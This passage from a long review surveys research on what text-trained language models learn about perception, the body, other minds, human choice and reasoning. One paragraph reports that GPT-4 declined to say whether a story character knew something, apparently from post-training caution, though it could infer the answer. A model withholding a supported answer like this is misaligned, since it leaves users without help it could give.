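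Some of the high scores may have come from arithmetic. The loudness test used eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a model with the decibel values could predict which tones sound similar by subtracting one value from another. Subtraction works less well for pitch, because people who grew up with Western music hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, even though other notes are closer in frequency. The models' ratings also rose at 12 semitones (one octave), and a map of GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral that turned once per octave. GPT-4's ratings of 23 colours produced the familiar colour wheel.

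When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations for pitch, and places in the vocal tract for consonants. Music theory and phonetics textbooks use the same vocabulary. A model may have learned from such books that octaves sound alike, as a deaf student could. The models could not have memorised the human ratings of pitch and consonants, which were new, but the general facts behind them have been in print for a long time. The results are good evidence that text contains a lot of information about the structure of perception, but they reveal little about how a model learned it.

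GPT-4's correlation was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but it improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that the improvement probably came from richer text, since training on images would not explain the gain in pitch.

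The same study also tested how the models named 330 colours in English and in Russian, choosing from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 reproduced this division when it answered in Russian, so it could put the same colour code in a different category depending on the language of the question. Its agreement score with English speakers was 0.59, compared with about 0.73 between two groups of English speakers. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people chose that name for only 15.

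### Smell, touch and the use of the torso

Similarity ratings cover only a few kinds of stimulus. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used 4,442 English words that thousands of people had rated on 18 features. Seven of these features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is, don't concern a particular sense or body part. Six measure how much people experience the thing through vision, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much people experience it by using their feet and legs, hands and arms, mouth, torso or head.

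The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, almost the same instructions as the human raters. When asked how much they experienced a thing through each sense, the GPT models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers changed the question to how much humans experience it. The study therefore tested what models have learned about human experience, and a model can answer correctly about the smell of a flower without having smelled one.

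*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports median correlations with human ratings of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on features that didn't involve a specific sense or movement. For sensory and motor features together, the medians were 0.35 and 0.57. Both models scored 0.90 or above on pleasantness, but only 0.38 and 0.58 on how much people use their feet and legs.

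People disagree more about some of these features than others, so the final version also compared each model with individual raters. The table shows the number of features on which there was no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
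| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then compared whole concepts by combining the ratings within each group of features. Two words are close if their ratings are similar across the group, so "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even if pasta and roses both smell strongly. The GPT models' ratings matched people's only slightly less well on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much less well on motor features. The Google models did much worse on both sensory and motor features than on non-sensory ones. So it isn't clear that text always conveys the senses badly, but all four models did poorly on movement.

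Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may describe movements less often than sights or sounds, which would make the information scarce in text. For example, people rarely write down which muscles they use to sit up in bed, because readers already know how to do it. Alternatively, knowledge of movement may depend more heavily on having moved. More or better text could help with the first problem but not the second.

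A third possibility is that the models knew more than their ratings showed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later study of how people rate words in context, cites work in which further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. That training might have taught the model new facts about bodies, or it might have taught it how people use an unfamiliar scale. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) tested newer models and found that the larger ones gave sensory ratings closer to people's than the smaller ones did, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

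### Whether pictures fill the gap

In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for some features than for others. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how strongly people experience a thing through vision, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a feature was related to vision in the human ratings accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 features, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The researchers took this as a sign that learning from images had helped, even with touch, which conveys shape as sight does.

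Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, accept this reading and suggest testing models of hearing and smell in the same way. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate their effects. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on their ratings. They present this as support for their main conclusion that models struggle with sensory and motor features. But if DeepSeek-V3 can match GPT-4, images were not necessary for most of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and more text or better training might have been enough.

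Matched pairs of models, one trained only on text and the other also on sensory data such as images, offer cleaner evidence when both take the same purely verbal test. Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) that if the two show no measurable difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for that task.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, ran such tests on 30 models, including several pairs made up of a text model and a version of it with added image training. One test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The image-trained model scored higher than its text-only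 partner in all four pairs given this test, but only by 2.3 percentage points on average. In the largest pair, the image-trained model scored 63.9 per cent and the text-only model 62.3 per cent. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent, while people scored 86 per cent.

Most models, including many trained on images, did worst on the visual questions. A small text-only version of Llama got 71 per cent of the questions about the other senses right, but only 38 per cent of the visual ones. The visual questions often involved rotating a shape or imagining the position of a body, whereas the others were more likely to ask about familiar properties, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. A model can learn from text that pineapples are rough, but text is much less likely to include which way the open side of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, so the model has to work that out. The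 poor visual scores may therefore come from weak spatial reasoning as much as from a lack of sight.

Their other test compared the models' internal representations of words, checking, for instance, whether "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". This is difficult for a system that learns from word patterns, because opposites appear in very similar sentences. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, got the highest overall score, at 72 per cent. Its image-trained counterpart, VisualBERT, got 64 per cent. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, did best on visual words, at 75 per cent. So image training can improve a model's knowledge of visible things, but adding pictures to a finished text model doesn't reliably do so. Most of the matched models were small, and their developers had added the images late. A model trained on text and images throughout might benefit more from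 the images.

### The look and sound of words

A written word has a shape on the page and a sound when read aloud. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) argues that text-only models miss this part of language altogether. The paper's benchmark, H-Test, is named after the letter H. ChatGPT could describe the letter correctly but answered that its top and bottom halves do not mirror each other.

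H-Test has ten tasks. In each one, a model gets 50 examples sorted into two groups and has to assign new examples to the right group. The groups might differ in whether the words rhyme, whether one word in the sentence starts with an unexpected capital, or whether the sentence ends with a punctuation mark. Readers usually notice the difference at a glance. Six commercial models averaged between 45 and 60 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Larger models from the same family did no better, nor did models given more examples. Asking a model to reason step by step usually made it worse. When one model had to classify a sentence about a kangaroo in a park with an umbrella, it discussed tranquillity and the weather, but the answer depended on the full stop at the end.

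Lee and Lim deliberately did not tell the models which property to look for, because a model that was told could solve the tasks using memorised facts, such as that "elephant" begins with E and E is a vowel. This makes the test harder to interpret, since a model could know all the spelling it needs and still fail to guess which property matters. Several of the tasks also don't depend on sight. For example, a blind person reading braille can tell whether a sentence ends with a full stop. Language models also read tokens rather than letters, which partly hides the spelling of words from them for reasons unrelated to sight.

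GPT-4 scored over 80 per cent on H-Test. Lee and Lim could not reproduce this a few weeks later, but the newer GPT-4o then scored similarly. Both models had learned from images, which fits the claim that the tasks need sensory experience. However, openly available models trained on images did not improve in the same way, and Lee and Lim say they can't explain what GPT-4o did differently. The models they tested are now several generations old. Their results show that training on large amounts of text had not taught those models to notice the form of words, but don't establish that text could never do so.

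### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it, although unlike text-only models they have bodies and other senses. Studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that blind people's concepts of colour resemble those of sighted people in many ways. Touch and hearing could have taught them a lot about shape and texture, but neither gives access to colour, so they must have learned about it from language or from conclusions they drew with its help.

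A blind person could learn what an animal looks like in two ways. They might remember what sighted people have said, such as that flamingos are pink, or they might work out the animal's appearance from other things they know about it. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal with wings can infer that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird, even if nobody has described one to them.

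In 2019, Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. Yang and colleagues report that blind people can learn about properties such as shape, texture and size through description and inference, but that the blind participants in the 2019 study had much more difficulty than the sighted ones in sorting animals by colour. This is surprising if blind people learn mainly from descriptions, because colour is easy to put into words. People say that polar bears are white, for example, but few ever describe the texture of a hippopotamus.

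Inference explains the pattern better. An animal's kind is a good guide to its skin and general shape, but not to its colour, since polar bears and black bears are both bears. Kim and colleagues favoured this explanation. In a published reply, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that people could also gain visual knowledge from patterns of word use. Someone who often hears bats mentioned with mice and squirrels might come to think of them as furry without being told so or consciously reasoning about it. Language models show that such patterns carry plenty of information about appearance, though this doesn't prove that blind people use them.

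A language model's strengths may differ from a blind person's. A model can learn an animal's colour from any of the many texts that state it, while a blind person has heard far fewer sentences and has little reason to remember that one. But the blind person has touched a cat and walked through a room, and so knows how fur feels and how much space an elephant would need. Blind people's success shows that people can learn a great deal about a missing sense through language, but not that someone with no senses at all could do the same.

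### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers whether a being with no senses could think. He says the usual argument that language models cannot genuinely think has two premises, that models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. Many philosophers have held something like the second premise. Aquinas, who made an exception for angels, wrote that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses.

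In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna held that the man would still be aware of his own existence. Chalmers goes further and asks us to imagine a "pure thinker" that has never had even the capacity to sense and can't form mental images. It might begin by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes, since this reasoning doesn't seem to require senses or a body.

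One objection is that human thought may involve the senses in ways we don't notice. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, for example, has argued that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers answers that the evidence supports this much better for concepts such as red than for concepts such as two. Even if it were true of every human concept, that would not rule out a different kind of thinker whose concepts have no sensory basis. His argument does infer what is possible from what we can coherently imagine, a step many philosophers distrust, and he describes it as a brisk overview rather than a proof. He doesn't claim that current models think, only that a lack of senses is not enough to show that they don't.

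He accepts that a pure thinker would have severe limits. It could think about logic, mathematics and causes, and consider the hypothesis that the world contains quantities related by certain laws. But it couldn't think about Barack Obama, because it would have no connection to him. Language removes some of these limits. A thinker that reads about Obama could refer to him by belonging to a community that uses his name, just as people refer to the Andromeda galaxy in Mandelkern and Linzen's example.

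A model that learned only from language would still lack a full understanding of red. Chalmers compares it with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can say which colours people find similar and why the sky looks blue, but she has never experienced seeing red. The colour wheel that Marjieh and colleagues recovered from GPT-4 and the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected are the kind of knowledge Mary has in her room. None of these tests could detect whether a model has any experience.

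Knowing how to do something with a body is different from knowing facts about it. A person may know all the physics of a bicycle and still fall off one, and Chalmers thinks a being without a body could not fully understand how to ride. But he also cites findings that researchers can adapt a text-only model to control a body with surprisingly little further training. This suggests that the model had already learned much of the background for the skill from text, such as what a door is for and which way it might open. It did not learn the skill itself from text, because the further training still had to connect that background to movement.

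Chalmers expects that adding senses to a powerful model would barely improve its performance on verbal tasks if its text already contained the same information. Yang and colleagues found only small differences between matched models, which is consistent with this, although those models were not especially powerful and some of their pictures had no equivalent in text. Likewise, if Mary were a perfect reasoner, leaving her room might not let her answer any question about colour that she couldn't answer before.

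It is less clear whether image training gives a model anything like the experience that Mary gains. A computer stores a picture as a sequence of numbers, and one could give those numbers to a text-only model as text. A powerful enough model might handle both forms equally well, so it seems odd to say that it senses the image but only reads the text. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards the view that a text-only model processing such a file might count as sensing in some way. Others could conclude from the same similarity that neither kind of model senses anything.

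## Reasoning, choice and social understanding in text-trained models

A stroke can cause global aphasia, which leaves a person unable to produce or understand more than a small set of words. Some people with global aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. If these abilities can survive the loss of language, a system that has learned only language may not have acquired them.

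### Language and thought in the brain

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers use it to match "are" to "dogs" rather than "bedroom" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and to accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things, such as winning an argument or giving directions, which also requires reasoning, social skill and knowledge of the world.

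A model can have formal competence without much functional competence. GPT-2's continuation of "The meaning of life is" was grammatical but made little sense. Mahowald and colleagues think formal competence appeared in models of about GPT-2's size, while functional competence was still patchy in the much larger models of 2024. They warn against inferring good thinking from good prose, and against dismissing a model's grasp of language because the model reasons badly.

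The distinction comes from brain research, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Researchers can locate a person's language areas by finding which parts of the brain respond more to sentences than to a similar task without language. They then scan the same person during other tasks. The language areas respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about someone else's beliefs. Other areas respond to these tasks instead.

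Brain scans show which areas are active, while studies of people with aphasia show what people can do without their language areas. People with severe aphasia have passed tests of logic, causal reasoning and understanding what another person believes. The researchers checked that these patients had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear. Conversely, some people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

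Evidence from childhood is more mixed. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with little or no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. This harms many aspects of their cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning. Even so, Fedorenko and colleagues report that people with this history can learn mathematics, reason about relations and develop sophisticated knowledge of the world.

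Language may still help with some kinds of thinking. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on two reasoning tests, one that involves sorting cards by a rule they have to discover and another that involves choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern. People may solve such problems partly by talking themselves through them. Alternatively, the strokes that caused the aphasia may also have damaged neighbouring areas that support reasoning, which is how Fedorenko and colleagues explain patients who lose both abilities. Either way, the correlation doesn't undermine the cases of people who reason well with almost no language.

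If the brain's language areas do none of the reasoning, a model could match everything those areas do and still be unable to reason. But people write down the results of their reasoning, and as the multiplication example showed, a model may have to learn the reasoning to predict those results well. Mahowald and colleagues accept that models acquire a variety of non-linguistic skills in this way, because people convey so much of what they know through language. The separation of language and reasoning in the brain doesn't limit what an artificial network can learn from what people write.

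Some skills may leave more of these products in text than others. In a 2025 symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, Anna Ivanova reported that language models consistently lacked physical and spatial knowledge but had a surprising amount of knowledge about social concepts. Social understanding is therefore a good place to look for thinking that a model could learn from text.

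### Following what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Children may acquire part of it through language, for example by hearing sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to find out how much of this ability a learner with no other social experience could acquire from exposure to language.

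In one of their stories, Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves it to a basket. Sean comes back wanting to read, and the passage ends with "Sean goes to get the book from the". The next word should be "box", because that is where Sean thinks the book is. In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the next word should be "basket". A model that always chose the book's real location would get only the second version right.

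The researchers wrote 12 such scenarios with 16 versions of each, all of them new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. Every passage mentioned both places twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which came last. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two words:

log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

For example, if a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds are about 1.1. The log-odds are positive when "box" is more likely and negative when "basket" is. If the model is sensitive to what Sean knows, they should be higher when he missed the move than when he saw it.

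GPT-3 passed this test. It favoured the correct place in 74.5 per cent of the passages, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. GPT-3's log-odds did not fully explain how Sean's knowledge affected people's answers. The researchers concluded that exposure to language can explain some, but probably not all, of the human ability.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded nearly half of the 1,156 online participants, mostly for failing to say where the object had been at the start and end of the story. Among everyone who answered with one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's. Attentive adults usually find such stories easy, so the higher figure, calculated after the exclusions, is probably fairer. This version of GPT-3 had also been post-trained on instructions, which may explain some of its success. When the researchers let the models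 produce the next word freely, it scored 73.4 per cent, while a version that had only been pretrained scored 60.4 per cent.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) helps with this second problem through a larger retest, which gave the same passages to 41 models whose parameters are public. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to what the character knew, and the average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing. The best score was 74.5 per cent, the same as GPT-3's, and was reached by versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. One of these had no instruction training, so post-training isn't necessary for that level of performance on this task. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher on average, but neither the number of training tokens nor instruction training made a clear difference.

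The retest also found a bias that people and models share. Both are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the last sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the" than when it begins "John looks for the book in the". This makes sense because people often say "John thinks" when they suspect he is wrong. The bias is about as strong in people as in the models, so people could in principle have learned it from patterns of word use. What John knows had a larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models, and this effect is harder to explain by patterns of word use.

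### Passing a test for the wrong reason

These 41 models are small by current standards. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a wider range of social skills. All three models answered the false-belief questions almost perfectly, as people did. GPT-4 also did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining characters' behaviour in short stories.

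GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. GPT-4 could explain why Jill might feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it typically answered that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every such story right. It could infer what Lisa probably knew but did not commit to an answer when asked directly whether she knew. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this caution may come from the measures developers take to stop models making unsupported claims, in which case post-training had hidden an ability that the model already had.

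Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the original faux pas questions, but the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know. Follow-up tests with other stories showed that it had succeeded because it tended to assume ignorance. The original scores alone were therefore misleading about both models.

Tomer Ullman used a simple change to a false-belief story to show that a model's success on such stories can be shallow. In a standard story, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label. It seemed to follow the familiar plot without accounting for what she could see.

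Strachan and colleagues confirmed Ullman's finding that GPT models do badly on altered stories of this kind, but they also gave the stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. People may also follow a familiar script, or overlook that one can see through a transparent container. The altered stories are still useful because they make it harder to pass by recognising a plot. But only if people pass a story is a model's failure on it evidence that models lack something people have, which is how Ullman's result is often read.

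In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail when the format changes slightly. They add that a model may correctly predict what someone believes and then not act on that prediction. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original studies that validated the tests. A high score for choosing the best response to an upset colleague doesn't guarantee that a model would respond well to one.

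### Acting on what someone else will do

Games can test whether players use their understanding of others. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player. To do well, players had to anticipate the employer's next move and how their own choices would affect it.

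Some models chose directly. Others had to predict the employer's move, and the program then used that prediction to select the best reply. The table shows the models' average points per round.

| Model | Choosing directly | Predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
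| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with predictions earned about as much as the 67 human players. The last column gives reason for caution, because DeepSeek gained seven points per round although its predictions were no better than guesses, and Gemini gained eight although its were worse. Accurate predictions of the employer can't explain these two gains. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so making a prediction each round may have helped partly by breaking up repetitive play.

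Sohail and colleagues therefore also fitted mathematical models to the sequence of choices, to see which kind of reasoning best explained them. For people, the best fit was a model in which players consider how their choices will influence the employer. The language models showed signs of similar reasoning, though these varied greatly from one language model to another. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed 184 people. However, the people had at most three seconds per choice, and GPT-5 is designed to reason before it answers. Its performance is good evidence of what a current system can do, but not of what it learned from text alone.

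Researchers also disagree about what success on such tests would prove. Trott and colleagues describe one view, that a system understands beliefs if it behaves as though it does. Many researchers already credit infants and chimpanzees with understanding because of how they behave. Others hold that a language model can't understand beliefs whatever it does, so any test it passes must be a bad one. Ullman takes a middle view, that a test can be valid for people but not for models, because the two may pass it in different ways.

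Trott and colleagues favour a strategy that the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for studying animals. A chimpanzee might learn a separate rule for what others do when their eyes are closed, when their heads are turned and when a barrier blocks their view. But if it treats all of these as cases of not seeing, the simplest explanation is that it has some concept of seeing. Likewise, if a model handled absent characters, transparent bags and misleading labels equally well, its success would be harder to explain by memorised plots.

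Probes like the one imagined for Maxi's story are another way to check. Zhu and colleagues trained them on two models with about seven billion parameters, and van Duijn and colleagues report that the probes could separately recover a character's belief and the true state of the story. The representations were better in larger models and in those with instruction training. So even fairly small models can track what Sean believes separately from where the book is.

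### Predicting the choices people make

Many of these tests have a right answer, but people often miss it in predictable ways. They may avoid a gamble that would pay off on average, or keep choosing an option that has stopped paying. A model of human thought should predict these choices too. Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the results of psychology experiments, is the most ambitious attempt to predict them with a language model.

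Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model built on Llama to predict human behavior in psychology experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They compiled data from more than 60,000 participants into a set called Psych-101 and rewrote each participant's session as text. In a gambling task, for example, the text gives the instructions, then records each choice and its payoff. The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones to predict the participants' choices.

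The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back, and compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better in almost every experiment. This is a fairly easy test, because Centaur had already learned from other participants how people usually behave in the same experiments. The researchers therefore tried it on a familiar task with a new cover story, a gambling task with an extra option, and logical reasoning problems of a kind missing from its training data. It predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in these tests too.

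Centaur learned from millions of recorded human choices as well as ordinary text, so its scores don't measure what a model can learn about human choice from ordinary text alone. Its advantage over Llama suggests that ordinary pretraining did not teach Llama everything it needed to predict what people do in experiments. Much of what Centaur learned may never have been in Llama's training text in a usable form, because published papers describe average results in detail but rarely print each participant's sequence of decisions.

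The main dispute is whether Centaur explains human choices or only predicts them. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) shares the doubts of Da Pelo and colleagues about inferring a mechanism from a close match between model and human behavior. He describes this mistake as treating alignment as explanation. He points out that people evolved to act with limited attention and memory in a physical and social world, while a language model learned to predict tokens. Two systems with such different histories could make the same choice through different mechanisms.

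The tests on new tasks partly answer this objection. A model that had only memorised the typical response in each experiment would do badly when the task changed, so Centaur must have learned something more general. But more than one mechanism could produce good predictions on a new task, so the tests don't show which one Centaur uses. Lin thinks such models are useful as simulators, which researchers can use to generate hypotheses and then check them with human participants.

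### Imitating one particular thinker

A model that predicts the average person well could still be poor at predicting how any individual thinks. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for individual habits of thought in the papers of 217 AI researchers. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. They then asked models to work out a problem from each researcher's newest topic as that researcher would.

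Each model did this under different conditions: with no examples, with examples from someone else, with the researcher's papers on earlier topics, or with the researcher's other papers on the new topic. If a model could learn from a person's writing how they think, the earlier papers should help it with the new topic. If it only imitated methods and vocabulary, the earlier papers should help much less than papers on the same topic.

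Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the researcher's habits. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for starting from the researcher's usual assumptions when it had no examples, 3.02 with the researcher's earlier papers and 3.55 with papers on the new topic. Qwen 3 scored 3.51, 3.51 and 4.07. Earlier papers helped a little in other ways, such as avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised. Examples from someone else lowered most of the scores, so whose work the models were given made a difference, but they carried little of the researcher's approach over to a new subject.

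The introductions may have contained too little of the thinking behind them for it to transfer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion, revision and the conventions of a field shape a published paper. The scores also depend on judgements by GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that may be better at recognising a shared topic than a shared way of thinking. The results show that a person's reasoning is difficult to recover from their finished work, but a diary or laboratory notebook might reveal more.

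### When thinking in words makes things worse

In the employee game, making a prediction first helped every model that did so. Writing out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, also helps models with mathematics and logic. But people do worse at some tasks when they have to put their thoughts into words. For example, people who have described a face can find it harder to recognise afterwards, perhaps because the description includes details such as brown eyes and a thin nose but leaves out the overall look.

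In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether models have the same difficulty, using six tasks on which verbal thinking or deliberation makes people worse. Chain of thought also made models substantially worse on three of them: recognising faces, sorting strings of letters by a hidden grammar, and learning categories that had exceptions to the obvious rule. People often learn the grammar task without being able to state the rules. On that task, o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, was up to 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. On the category task, models that reasoned in words kept returning to the obvious rule.

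On the other three tasks, deliberation did not harm models' performance as it harms people's. In one of them, choosing between options with many features, a person who tries to weigh everything may forget some of it, but a model can keep the whole list in its context window. So the shared failures seem to come from information that words don't capture, while some of the human failures come from memory limits that models don't have.

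In the symposium by Lupyan and colleagues, Tom Griffiths cites these results as one way language fails to capture all of human cognition. They also make it misleading to picture a language model as thinking entirely in words, even if its training data consist of words. When GPT-4o classifies a string of letters without explaining its reasoning, it relies on patterns in its activations that, like a person doing the same task, it may be unable to describe.

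### Unfamiliar problems and the case against language alone

A model that has learned to think should be able to handle problems unlike those in its training data. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, a result that would be hard to explain if the system could only repeat what it had read. But Astra learned from more than text, and its score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes each puzzle state to the model and manages the record of its earlier moves.

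In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues that learning from language is the wrong place to start. He notes that mice learn to move around and handle objects without language, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, and that young children reason about objects and other people before they can talk. He concludes that brains are built from the start to model the world and choose actions, and that language later makes this ability much more powerful. A language model has to learn in the opposite order, acquiring everything by finding patterns in what people say.

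He thinks this explains why AI systems' abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play noughts and crosses successfully. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got every question right on the same contest but less than 75 per cent right on one for third and fourth graders, which a person who could do the harder contest would find easy.

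These failures, like Astra's successes, are weak evidence about what models can learn from text, because both models were also trained with reinforcement learning. The failures do suggest that a high score on one test doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on another. Tenenbaum predicts that systems built by scaling up prediction will generalise weakly and unpredictably beyond their training data. A strong result on unfamiliar puzzles counts against that prediction, but his claim that language alone is not enough could still be true, because the system that achieved the result learned from much more than language.

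His more direct evidence concerns judging from a picture whether a tower of blocks will fall. In a study published in January 2025 by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, models trained on images could name the blocks' colours but struggled to match people's judgements of the tower's stability. An earlier computer model by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick matched those judgements closely by reconstructing the scene and running a rough physical simulation of what would happen next. It needed no training on the task and could also predict whether bumping a table would knock off more red or more yellow blocks.

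Tenenbaum and his colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions, such as several tall stacks of red blocks near the middle of a table. People could still predict which colour would fall. The researchers had a language model translate each description into a program and ran the simulation several times. The simulation's average predictions matched people's almost as well as they had with pictures. Text can therefore describe a situation fully without including the procedure for reasoning about it. The descriptions contained enough information to answer the question, but readers still had to imagine the scene and work out what would happen.

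It is still an open question whether a language model could learn such a procedure from text. People who write about falling objects usually report the outcome, and a model might learn to simulate physics to predict it, as the model trained on Othello moves learned to track the board. Or it might learn rules of thumb that work for common cases, as the model trained on planetary orbits seems to have done. Tenenbaum's approach avoids the problem by supplying the simulation separately, but he acknowledges that human scientists have written at least part of the code for the most successful versions. An account of human thought would also have to explain how people come to have such programs in their heads.

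His group's latest prototype uses the language model for more of this work. The prototype has to judge how strong each competitor is from the results of several canoe races. The language model suggests factors that might matter, such as effort and strength, and writes a small program relating them to the results. A separate procedure then calculates which strengths are most likely. When the researchers added surprising facts, such as a competitor having a stomach virus, the prototype's judgements were closer to people's than the language model's were when it reasoned alone. The language model had learned from text that illness makes people weaker, but it needed help to use that to infer who was strong.

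## How closely language models match recordings of the brain

Tests of reasoning and social understanding mostly compare models' answers with people's. Researchers can also compare internal processing by giving a model the same sentences that people read or hear while a machine records their brain activity. They can then predict part of that activity from the model's internal states. Some researchers conclude that training models to predict text has led them to process language much as people do. Others think the predictions mostly reflect simpler things, such as the meanings of single words.

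### From sentences to a score

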